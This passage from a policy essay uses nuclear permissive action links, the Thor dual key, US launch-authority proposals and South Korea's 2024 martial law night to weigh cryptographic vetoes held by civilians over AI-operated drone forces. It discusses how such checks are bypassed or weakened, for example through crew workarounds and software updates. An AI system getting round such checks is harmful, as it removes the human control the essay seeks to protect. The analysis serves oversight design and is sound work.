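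The 1973 manual alone does not prove the claim about zeros, because "under normal conditions" leaves open what a crew did in a war. Blair fills that gap with the checklist and his own memory of two years' service. The military has given Congress a flat denial and a description of the procedure, but neither explains why the manual changed. The digits hardly matter, though, because the command's own historian says the enabling code was inside the bunker until 1977. If so, the crew could unlock the missiles without hearing from anybody, and the lock gave no protection against them even if the denial is true word for word.

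When this began is less certain. The press reports that prompted the committee's question dated its start to 1962, but that is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department still waiting for a feasibility study in August 1963.

Blair had pressed for working codes since leaving the air force, and in 1977 he published an article with Garry Brewer on the risk that terrorists might seize a launch centre. Bellovin credits him with the change to working codes. The command's history instead attributes it to a programme called Rivet Save, which reduced the number of crew members, by a third according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*. The smaller force had to return to alert duty more often, so the command wanted to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. It could then no longer rely on them to watch each other, so it introduced working codes. Blair's campaign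 may have helped, but the contemporary record points to staffing costs.

The air force therefore adopted Wiesner's solution of putting the unlocking code in the launch order, fifteen years after he proposed it for Europe. The system still works roughly this way. Air Force Global Strike Command says that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes, and an officer there compares enabling a missile to cocking a gun.

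If Blair is right, the missiles were officially locked for years but unlocked in practice, and no civilian outside the air force seems to have checked. A civilian key holder for a drone force could avoid McNamara's mistake by picking a drone at random, taking it to a firing range, sending it an order without the required signatures and seeing whether the weapon stays locked. The people who choose the drone and run the test would have to work for the key holder, and they would have to repeat the test, because a general could disable the lock the following week.

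### Forces without locks

British nuclear bombs had nothing like a PAL. The BBC reported in 2007 that until the Royal Air Force retired its last ones in 1998, crews armed them with a simple key of the kind used for bicycle locks. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended PALs in 1966, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might disobey clear orders. Britain's missile submarines do not need a code from London either. Orders to fire pass through strict checks, but the crew is physically able to launch on its own. The usual justification is that an enemy could destroy the British government with a few minutes' warning, and submarines that needed a code from London could not then retaliate, so they would not deter such an attack. Each prime minister leaves a sealed letter on board with instructions for that case.

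American missile submarines also had no external lock until the 1990s, partly because radio reaches submerged submarines poorly. The dangers that had worried Congress in Germany did not arise either, since neither an ally nor an invading army could get to a submarine on foot. A launch also needed the cooperation of many people on board. In the 1990s the navy introduced a system in which the crew needs a code from outside the submarine to get a launch key, which showed that engineers could deal with the radio problem.

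Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, explains these differences by distinguishing assertive from delegative control. Under assertive control, civilians limit what the armed forces can physically do, through locks, separate custody and detailed rules. Under delegative control, they give the armed forces the weapons and the means to use them, and rely on officers' professionalism to follow orders. Assertive control suits the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, and delegative control suits the "always" side. Which one a government leans towards depends on how much it trusts the people holding the weapons and how much it fears that an enemy will cut them off.

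The United States chose locks for the weapons on German runways because it had doubts about who held them. Both governments delegated control to submarine crews because submarines are hard to reach and easy to lose contact with, and the crews were highly trusted. The Royal Navy's reply to Zuckerman is almost a definition of delegative control. Minuteman doesn't fit this pattern, because McNamara believed that he had assertive control while the air force, by Blair's account, ran the missiles delegatively without telling him.

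In Feaver's terms, a permission design for automated forces is assertive, and a stop design is delegative until somebody sends the stop order. Delegation made sense for submarines because civilians were relying on officers with training, careers and consciences. When AI does the officers' work, a government that delegates is relying on software, or on the few people who control it, so the Royal Navy's argument for doing without a lock no longer applies.

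### From bombs to drones

PALs show that a party can keep others from using a weapon for decades without physically possessing it. A German squadron had the aircraft, the pilots and the bombs on the runway but needed the code from the Americans, who in turn needed the German crews to fly the mission. These terms let two governments that did not entirely trust each other share a weapon. This arrangement between separate authorities is the best support nuclear history offers for a cryptographic veto. Within the American chain of command, by contrast, the codes came down from the president and gave nobody a way to block him.

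The comparison with PALs is weaker for forces that need many frequent authorizations. The United States has a few thousand nuclear warheads, and no president has used one in war since the first PALs were installed, so the codes are needed only in drills and in a catastrophe. If a country at war had 500 groups of drones and gave each a new mandate every six hours, its key holders would receive 2,000 mandates a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take almost 67 hours. The key holders could sign mandates for larger areas and longer periods, which would leave more decisions to the machines and the staff. They could also share the work among dozens of deputies, but somebody could then steal a deputy's key or influence the deputy.

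Arming a nuclear weapon is also a single physical step that a lock can block, and everyone agrees that it is the step that matters. A drone force can do damage without releasing a weapon, by surrounding a parliament, jamming a television station's signal, following opposition leaders or finding targets for somebody else's artillery. A lock on the weapons would stop none of that, but requiring a signature for every action would ground the force whenever the key holders were late. The designers of a cryptographic veto must therefore decide in advance which actions need a signature, a question that PAL engineers never faced. John Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards particular tasks.

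Engineers can bury a PAL in a weapon that sits in a vault and that few people have reason to open, but technicians have to open drones constantly to repair them and install new software, perhaps every few weeks in a war. Every update is a chance for the armed forces to weaken the check, deliberately or by accident, and a central update could weaken it on every drone at once. By Blair's account, Strategic Air Command could weaken the lock on Minuteman without any such update, just by choosing the code. The obvious precaution for drones is to keep the checking module separate from the software that changes, and to let nobody alter it without the key holders' signatures.

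Wiesner's argument about radio links also applies poorly to autonomous drones. He could say that a lock needed no extra connection, because a nuclear weapon waits for an order anyway. Armies want these drones partly because they can keep working without orders when the enemy jams the radio, so a code from outside is a new requirement. Commanders who object to it will have a better case than the air force had.

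Congress has been more willing to write principles into law for nuclear weapons than for drones. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons. This provision is a statement of policy, and the McNamara story is a good reason to want something that an inspector can test.

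## A second approver for nuclear launch orders

The code locks on American nuclear weapons cannot stop a bad order from the president, because a genuine launch order carries the codes that open them. American law does not require anyone else to consent to the order. The United States once shared control of 60 missiles with Britain, whose officers held their own key. Scholars and members of Congress have since proposed adding a second American approver, but the Constitution limits who that could be.

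### How a crew knows an order is genuine

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows a launch order from the president to the missile. The president has a plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. To order a strike, he contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and uses the code to prove who he is. People often call this code "the nuclear codes", but it doesn't unlock the weapons.

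The centre's staff then turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is authentic and codes that unlock the missiles. They could send it within a minute. Each launch crew takes a sealed card from a safe and compares its codes with those in the message.

The president proves his identity to the centre, which then proves its own identity to the crews. The crews rely on the centre to have checked the president's identity, and no step tests the order itself.

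The two-person rule does not fill this gap. Minuteman missiles are organised in squadrons of 50, each with five launch crews of two officers. A crew casts one vote when both officers turn their keys at the same time, and any two votes launch the missiles, so the squadron is a two-of-five threshold scheme. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch could still go ahead if six of the ten officers refused. One officer can block his own crew's vote, but at least four crews would have to withhold theirs to stop the squadron.

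Requiring two officers per crew keeps a lone officer from launching without an order. Requiring only two crews allows retaliation even if an enemy destroys three control centres. Neither rule was meant to restrain the president, and all ten officers answer to him.

Refusal has a better chance higher in the chain of command, when there is time. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning, he would first ask why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal, and states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. *President and Bomb*, a 2018 Foreign Affairs article by the Columbia professors Richard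 Betts and Matthew Waxman, recounts how a senator pressed Kehler on this in 2017. Kehler said he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed, but when asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the episode raises the question of who was really in charge. Schlesinger had no formal role in a launch, so his check would have worked only if officers had followed his instruction over the president's order.

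The president's sole authority began partly as a check on the military. In July 1945 the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and Knight-Boyle finds little sign that President Truman was involved in issuing it. She thinks this is probably a major reason he took control of the weapons that August. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still counts keeping the decision out of military hands as a virtue of the system. Giving a general a veto would weaken that protection, which is a reason to look for civilian approvers.

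### Two keys in Britain

Between 1958 and 1963 the British government had a physical veto over American Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain. The missiles had a range of 1,500 miles and carried a 1.44-megaton warhead. Royal Air Force crews operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the arrangement worked.

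The agreement of February 1958 required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. The American officer took orders from Strategic Air Command, and the British crew took theirs from the Air Ministry in London. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so Britain could prevent a launch, and a missile launched without American approval would have delivered an unarmed warhead.

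The Minuteman officers also have two keys, but they serve the same president. The RAF officer took his orders from London, and no president could dismiss him. Washington accepted this limit when it badly wanted missiles within range of the Soviet Union and needed British territory to put them on. The British government needed the veto too, because the Labour opposition was attacking it over American nuclear operations in Britain. During the negotiations, the government asked for a clause on missiles at American bases that "would at least appear" to give it some physical control.

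The second key added almost no time to a launch, which took 15 minutes. The officers turned their keys in the last of five phases, after the crew had fuelled the missile. Keeping the warheads in separate American custody would have added far more time. Under the first plans, crews would have fitted the warheads only when a crisis developed, which would have taken 57 hours from a central store at Lakenheath or 24 hours from stores at the main bases. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The decision in May 1960 favoured readiness, and the warheads were fitted to the missiles.

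A briefing for the American secretary of state objected that the only real American control would then be one of the firing keys. Twigge and Scott do not rule out that British crews could have armed the missiles themselves, since Thor never had Permissive Action Links. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch. The two governments had equal vetoes on paper, but the American veto depended on that one man, who worked among a British crew.

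The equipment also had a fault. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to fix the problem on every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. A civilian key holder for a drone force could pay crews to look for ways around its key system and report what they found.

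The keys controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Washington was then treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them. Moscow could have read the Thors' readiness the same way, and Washington could not use its key to prevent the alert.

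The two governments also probably could not have reached a joint decision as fast as the crews could launch. Before the crisis, the Air Ministry was still working out how to bring "the political machinery" into line with the weapon's readiness. Cross later recalled that he could not reach the ministry or Strategic Air Command by telephone during the crisis, although according to records the chief of the Air Staff contacted him on 27 October.

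Britain had decided to give up Thor that summer. The defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, cited its expense and its weakness as a retaliatory weapon, not the dual key.

### Cabinet officers or Congress

In November 2017 a Senate committee held the first congressional hearing in 41 years on changing the president's launch authority. A few days later, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed requiring two certifications for any presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would have to certify that the order was valid, meaning that it definitely came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either official could delegate this task, and neither certification would be necessary if an enemy had attacked.

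In Torges's terms, the defense secretary's certificate protects the integrity of command and the attorney general's protects its soundness. Neither officer certifies that the strike is a good idea. A defense secretary who had heard the president give the order and thought it catastrophic would apparently still have to certify it. Betts and Waxman care more about including the secretary in the decision, where he could argue against it. *President and Bomb* also offers a weaker version of the attorney general's role, in which he could certify that a meaningful legal review had taken place. This would be a weak veto, since he could certify that the review took place even if it found the strike illegal.

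The president could adopt the rule by executive order, or Congress could pass it as a law. An executive order would meet less resistance, but the president could waive it. Betts and Waxman think a law would give officers more confidence to refuse an order that lacks the certificates.

Either way the certificates would be documents, so the check would still depend on officers noticing that one was missing and refusing to go on. Engineers could turn the check into a cryptographic veto by making the missiles' equipment require both signatures. But a missile in a silo cannot detect whether the country is under attack, so the exemption for retaliation would require somebody to confirm the attack with another key. Whoever held that key could use it to release a first strike.

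Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to decide instead. The Senate text of their *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. According to *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan 2017), a legal memorandum for Congress, the United States has not declared war since the Second World War, and the more common authorisations to use military force would not meet this condition.

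The 2025 text differs from the one Mulligan analysed in who decides whether a strike counts as first use. Under the 2017 text, the president himself determined whether the enemy had launched first, so a president willing to lie, or fooled by a false alarm, could have escaped the rule. Under the 2025 text, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must first confirm to him that a nuclear strike has hit the United States, its territories or its allies. This closes the gap, but it makes both officials approvers for retaliation. Read literally, it might also forbid a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air.

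Blair raised a different worry in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. A war can last for years, and a president might decide on an ill-conceived nuclear strike long after Congress had declared war. Express authorisation for the strike would help only if Congress made it narrow and time-limited, like the mandate in order 412.

Neither proposal is in force. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2017 that the Markey-Lieu bill lacked the bipartisan support it needed. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* reports that an earlier version had 82 co-sponsors in the House. Markey and Lieu introduced the current versions in January 2025, and in mid-2026 the tracking sites Congress Docket and WTFVote still showed no step beyond referral to committees. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026.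 The Congressional Research Service lists another House bill, H.R. 8902, which would only require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Congress would have nothing it could withhold to block the strike.

### Objections

The most common objection is that there would be no time for a second approval. A Russian land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine perhaps half that, so by some estimates the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Both proposals address this by exempting retaliation.

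The hard case for a second approver is a pre-emptive strike against an enemy who is visibly preparing to launch. Betts and Waxman admit in *President and Bomb* that delay could matter there. But they argue that a force able to survive an attack and strike back makes pre-emption unnecessary, and that the United States should plan to pre-empt with conventional weapons if it must. This seems right for nuclear weapons, because an unnecessary nuclear war is worse than a missed chance to limit one. An exemption for responses to an attack would be useless for drones, however. Almost every drone strike is such a response once a war has started, so the approvers would have to sign mandates in advance.

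An enemy could also kill the approvers or cut them off. If the defense secretary and the attorney general are each reachable 90 percent of the time, the chance of reaching both is 81 percent. If each has an equally reachable deputy who may sign instead, the chance of getting both approvals rises to 98 percent. These figures assume that the four officials become unreachable independently, but an attack on Washington could kill all of them at once. With retaliation exempt, killing them would stop only an American first strike, so an enemy would gain much less. A single key holder is vulnerable too. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI later found the card in the trash.

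Deputies also create a danger, because four people can now supply two signatures. A president who expected his defense secretary to refuse could leave him off the call, declare him unreachable and ask the deputy. To prevent this, someone other than the president would have to decide when a deputy may sign.

The most serious weakness of the Betts and Waxman proposal is that the president could dismiss an approver who refused. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy refused, and the third in line carried out the order that evening. Betts and Waxman do not discuss dismissal, but *President and Bomb* makes a relevant argument, that the certificates should delay an irrational order long enough for the cabinet to use the 25th Amendment to remove the president from power. Firing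 two cabinet members during a crisis would also alarm the rest of the government.

A cryptographic check could add to the delay. If each approver had a personal key, and a successor's key worked only after, say, 72 hours, the president would gain no immediate advantage by firing an approver. The delay would do little harm for a first nuclear strike, which can usually wait. A drone force in the middle of a war could not wait three days every time a key holder resigned or died, so it would need more key holders and a rule that lets fewer than all of them approve an order.

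Finally, some critics fear that enemies would see a second approver as weakness. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. It is hard to know how much of that is due to the president deciding alone. War on the Rocks notes that many other nuclear states give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the military staff, though the details are often unclear. The objection is stronger against the Markey-Lieu bill, because American and NATO strategy has always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, and allies who rely on that option would have to count on a vote in Congress. The Betts and Waxman proposal would keep the option, and the certificates would make officers less likely to refuse an order because they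 doubted it was genuine.

### Who could hold the key under the Constitution

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, while Article I gives Congress its war powers, including the power to make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces. Hardly anyone disputes that the president may respond to an attack without asking Congress. In the Prize Cases, which arose from Lincoln's blockade of southern ports in the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that he must do so. The dispute is about who controls the first use of nuclear weapons.

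Courts usually apply a test to such conflicts from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against a law. A president who ignored a law requiring a second approver would be in the last situation, where he could prevail only if the Constitution gives the power to him exclusively.

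Opponents of such laws say that choosing weapons is a battlefield decision for the commander in chief alone. Supporters say that rules for the armed forces can include rules about their weapons. Mulligan finds that the Supreme Court has perhaps only once recognised an exclusive presidential power in foreign relations, in a 2015 case about recognising foreign states' territory. An older congressional report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Views Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations*, found that no court had ever struck down a law for intruding on the commander in chief's authority. This record favours Congress, but less than it seems to, because courts have avoided deciding most such disputes.

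If the courts stay out, an officer who receives an order without the certificates has to choose between the president's view of the law and Congress's. A technical lock would spare the officer that choice, at least until the president ordered technicians to remove it. Congress's legal position would probably also be stronger if it made the lock a condition of funding new weapons. Mulligan's *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* links the old dispute over war powers to laws that restrict weapons the military already has.

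Congress has tried to write a stop design into law before. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 declares that the president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific law, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. He must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally must withdraw the forces after 60 days if Congress has not approved. Another provision allowed Congress to order them home at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president does not sign. Senator William Fulbright proposed adding a ban on using nuclear weapons first without Congress's approval, but the final text left it out.

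Ten years later, in INS v. Chadha, the Supreme Court ruled on a similar device in immigration law. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives, acting alone as the statute allowed, voted to reverse that decision. The Court held this "legislative veto" unconstitutional because when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both houses must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to veto it.

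A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so most lawyers concluded that the War Powers Resolution's provision for ordering troops home this way was invalid too. Its defenders can reply that Chadha concerned a power Congress had delegated to the executive, whereas the power to declare war belongs to Congress. Congress has since mostly relied on joint resolutions, which the president can veto, as President Trump did on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a president with the support of 34 senators can continue military action.

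If Congress holds a key, the choice between permission and stop designs is therefore also a legal one. If the law let drones fight until Congress voted to withdraw its signature, the withdrawal would look very much like the veto in Chadha. If the law instead forbade an attack until Congress passed another law authorising it, Congress could block the attack by doing nothing. The Markey-Lieu bill works this way. The official who signed the mandate would only be confirming that the authorising law existed. The president could veto the original restriction, so Congress would need his consent or two thirds of both houses to enact it.

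A key held by one legislator would be harder to defend. The Arms Control Association describes a proposal that would require the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree on a launch. The speaker's refusal would have legal force without a vote by either house. The Supreme Court also ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress may not give the job of carrying out a law to an official it can remove, and the House can remove its speaker.

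A president would find federal judges the hardest approvers to replace, because they serve for life. But they decide disputes between parties, normally after the fact, and have often declined to rule on war powers. The Arms Control Association calls the idea of giving the Supreme Court a role in launch decisions "ludicrous". The nearest precedent is the court that approves intelligence surveillance in secret, before it begins. It applies a statutory test to each application, and a judge approving drone mandates would need an equally definite test. The judge could then refuse a mandate that covered a domestic protest, for example, but would have little basis for refusing one that was merely reckless.

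Making the second approver an executive officer fits the Constitution best, because the decision stays within the president's own branch. But the president can dismiss the officer, and Congress has limited power to prevent this. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could remove a postmaster. A three-day waiting period before a successor's key works might survive a court challenge, because the president could still dismiss anyone. The president's lawyers would argue that it prevents the commander in chief from giving an effective launch order during that time. No court has considered such a rule.

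## South Korea's martial law night, December 2024

In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but parliament voted to lift it. Both were civilian authorities with powers under the same constitution, so their clash is a practical test of which civilians should hold a veto. It also gives some idea of how quickly each possible key holder could have acted.

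### From 22:27 to 04:30

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised address at 22:27 on 3 December, accusing the main opposition party of paralysing the state with impeachments and budget cuts. The party held 170 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament. Yoon's decree banned the Assembly's activities, but the constitution lets a majority of its members, at least 151, require the president to lift martial law. For the next two and a half hours, lawmakers tried to reach the chamber while police and soldiers tried to stop them.

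Police closed the gates, and some members climbed over the fence. Helicopters carrying special forces landed at about 23:40. At 00:31 Yoon telephoned Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander. Kwak testified that the president said too few members seemed to have arrived for a vote and ordered him to break down the door and drag lawmakers out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial*. Over the next five minutes Yoon called Lee Jin-woo, the general in charge of defending the capital, three times. Oh Se-jin (2026) reports in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh21 that Yoon told Lee to have four soldiers carry each member out. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building at around 00:36. The session opened at 00:48, and at 01:02 all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave at 01:11. Yoon did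 not accept the vote until 04:26, and his cabinet lifted martial law four minutes later.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers (JURIST, *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers*, 2025). His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, claimed he had told commanders to bring out the "yowon" (commandos), not the "euiwon" (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025). The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had given the order, and its eight justices unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025.

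On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and Kim to 30 years. The judges called sending the military to the Assembly the core of the case, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon has appealed, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). A related judgment became final in November 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for the former intelligence chief, who had falsely claimed that Yoon never ordered politicians' arrests, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026).

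On paper, the constitution already had a permission design, which required the prime minister and the ministers concerned to countersign the declaration, and a stop design, which let the Assembly vote to end martial law. Yoon declared martial law without the countersignatures, and soldiers' orders did not depend on them. The Assembly's vote worked only because at least 151 members, the majority required, could get into the chamber and the soldiers left afterwards.

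### How much the soldiers' reluctance mattered

The Constitutional Court said that citizens' resistance and the restraint of the military and police made it possible for the Assembly to vote so quickly, but it did not say how much each contributed (*Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court's Ruling*, trans. cafebluecafe). *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) lists officers who questioned or refused orders that night, but later evidence has made several of these accounts less clear.

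Accounts differ on how long the helicopters were delayed. Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that the colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul refused them entry three times because they would not explain their purpose, delaying them by 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, obtained the radio transcripts, which show the helicopters holding for 12 minutes, from 22:59 to 23:11. Even counting from the first refusal, which Won puts at 22:46, the delay was 25 minutes. Twelve minutes could still have mattered, since the vote came only 26 minutes after the soldiers broke in.

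Kwak told parliament a week later that he had asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting the electricity to keep people out. They told him clearly that he could not, and he agreed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak passed on the president's order by secure phone between 00:50 and 01:00. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports that the order included cutting the power if necessary. If both men are right, Kwak held the order for at least 19 minutes and passed it on when the members were about to vote.

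Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded a security group under Lee, made the most famous refusal. Won writes that Cho received an order to bring out the lawmakers, thought it wrong and told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The government gave him a medal in September 2025. According to Oh's minute-by-minute account, Lee gave Cho the order at about 00:42, when 15 of his soldiers had already climbed into the grounds. Cho asked Lee a minute later to reconsider and did not pass the order on. But he did pass on the order that replaced it, which was to clear a way through the people blocking the entrance so that the special forces could bring lawmakers out. He told the follow-up unit of 50 soldiers to wait near the bridge at about 01:20, 18 minutes after the vote.

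One special prosecutor decided not to charge Cho, concluding that he had contributed decisively to ending martial law early. A second charged him in August 2026 with playing an important part in the insurrection. His trial opened in November, and OhmyNews (2026) reports that the prosecutors suspect he changed sides only after the Assembly had voted. His lawyers deny all the charges and say he could not tell at the time which of his orders were unlawful. His call to the bridge cannot have helped the vote take place. His silence at 00:42 may have helped a little, though 15 soldiers could hardly have emptied the chamber alone.

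Other refusals had clearer results. Won reports that the legal director of an army corps told her superiors that the declaration was unconstitutional, and that the corps sent no troops. The police chief ignored an order to arrest politicians, but he had sent the officers who closed the Assembly's gates, and the court gave him 12 years in prison. Many of the others who held back on some orders had also carried out others. In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years and Lee to 15, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The commander who had advised Kwak against pushing further into the building got 12 years for leading the troops who broke its windows.

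Confusion also helped by delaying reinforcements. Some helicopters went back for more soldiers, who were slow to board, and a crew member reported that they hadn't approached yet. The soldiers landed at 01:14, 12 minutes after the vote. This delay seems to have been unintentional, and a drone force would not have had it.

These officers described their own reluctance while facing prosecution or public disgrace, so they had reason to exaggerate it. South Korea is also only one case, in which the soldiers knew the country was at peace and could see a crowd of unarmed citizens. It cannot show how often soldiers' refusal stops a coup, or whether these officers would have acted the same way if Yoon had sent them earlier and in larger numbers. An aide to the defence minister testified that after the vote Yoon said he should have sent 1,000 soldiers to the Assembly, according to The Asia Business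 Daily's *Aide Kim Yonghyun*.

### The same night with machines

The following is a thought experiment, not evidence. Suppose machines had replaced the roughly 1,500 soldiers, while the politicians, police and crowd behaved as they really did. The machines can fly to the Assembly, hold its doors and carry people out. Each has an untampered module that checks orders for the required signatures, and it obeys any order that has them. The machines reach the building at 23:00 because nobody questions the flight and nobody has to board a helicopter.

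**Only the president holds a key.** Yoon signs at 22:27, and nobody else can block anything for the rest of the night, so the veto offers no protection against his own unlawful order. The vote probably never happens, because by his own estimate too few members had arrived at 00:31, even though the helicopters had not landed until 23:40. If the members do vote, the machines stay until Yoon signs a withdrawal order, and in reality he held out for more than three hours after the vote.

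**The defence minister must also sign.** Under this rule, Kim could have blocked the operation before it began, but he would not have, since he testified that he had recommended martial law himself (The Korea Times, 2025). His predecessor, Shin Won-sik, might have refused. Shin reportedly objected when Yoon spoke of declaring martial law at a dinner in March 2024, and by September Yoon had moved him to another post and given the ministry to Kim. A three-day wait before a new minister's key worked would not have restrained Yoon, who had planned for months. The prime minister would have been a better second signatory, since most of the cabinet reportedly opposed the declaration. But he reportedly signed a backdated version afterwards and then asked for it to be destroyed, so he might have given way under pressure.

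**The Assembly must sign before troops enter the capital.** Yoon cannot get 151 votes, so the machines stop at the city limits. The members who oppose him do not have to gather or climb a fence, because the machines stay out unless the Assembly acts. This is by far the strongest protection of the four arrangements, but it has two gaps. Lee's units belonged to the Capital Defense Command, which already had forces in Seoul, so the rule would have to cover the Assembly's grounds as well as the city limits. It would also have to cover police machines, because the police closed the gates.

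The drawback is that a hostile majority could leave the capital undefended. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so an invasion might not leave time for a vote. The law could exempt responses to an attack, as the American nuclear proposals do, but a president could abuse the exemption by provoking one. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave Yoon 23 years in prison, reduced from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that he was accused of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had attacked, the exemption would have unlocked the machines in Seoul. The Assembly's key would not have stopped the drones either, because they were flying away from the capital.

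A narrower rule would hinder defense much less. The machines could defend Seoul without the Assembly's approval, but they would need a signature from the institution concerned to enter a few places, such as the Assembly, the courts and the election commission. An army rarely needs to enter a parliament to repel an invasion. If enemy commandos were inside, as Kim's story about "yowon" implied, the speaker could sign to let the machines in.

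**The Assembly can sign a stop order.** The machines start work when the president signs, so the Assembly can only stop them after they have begun. Under the existing rule, it can do nothing until 151 members are in the chamber, and machines that closed the building at 23:00 would probably have prevented that. Since 190 members voted that night, the vote would have failed if the machines had kept out 40 of them.

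Each member could instead carry a personal key, and any 151 of the 300 could sign a stop order from home. Members would not have to get past the fence, but the government could shut down the phone network or seize their devices. The Constitutional Court found that the defence minister had ordered a military agency to trace 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders. Members might also sign out of fear, without having met or debated. A smaller group, say any 30 members, could be allowed to stop the machines for 12 hours while the others gathered. That group could also interrupt a lawful operation, so the law would have to limit how often and where it could use this power.

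The Assembly's stop would have to override later orders too. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports testimony from an aide to Lee that Yoon, in a call that night, told Lee to keep trying to get inside even if the motion passed, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times. If the machines obeyed the most recent valid signature, the president could cancel the stop a minute later. They would have to refuse his orders to enter the building until the Assembly released them. The stop would also have to reach them through radio equipment that the defence ministry runs.

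### Ministers, lawmakers or judges

A rerun of that night with a legislative key favours the Assembly because the opposition happened to control it. Such a key checks a president only as long as his own party cannot supply the signatures. On 7 December, four days after the declaration, Yoon's party boycotted the first vote to impeach him, and the motion failed because only 195 members took part, five short of the two thirds required. A second vote succeeded a week later. If his party had held 151 seats, many of its members might have signed whatever he asked, or stayed away.

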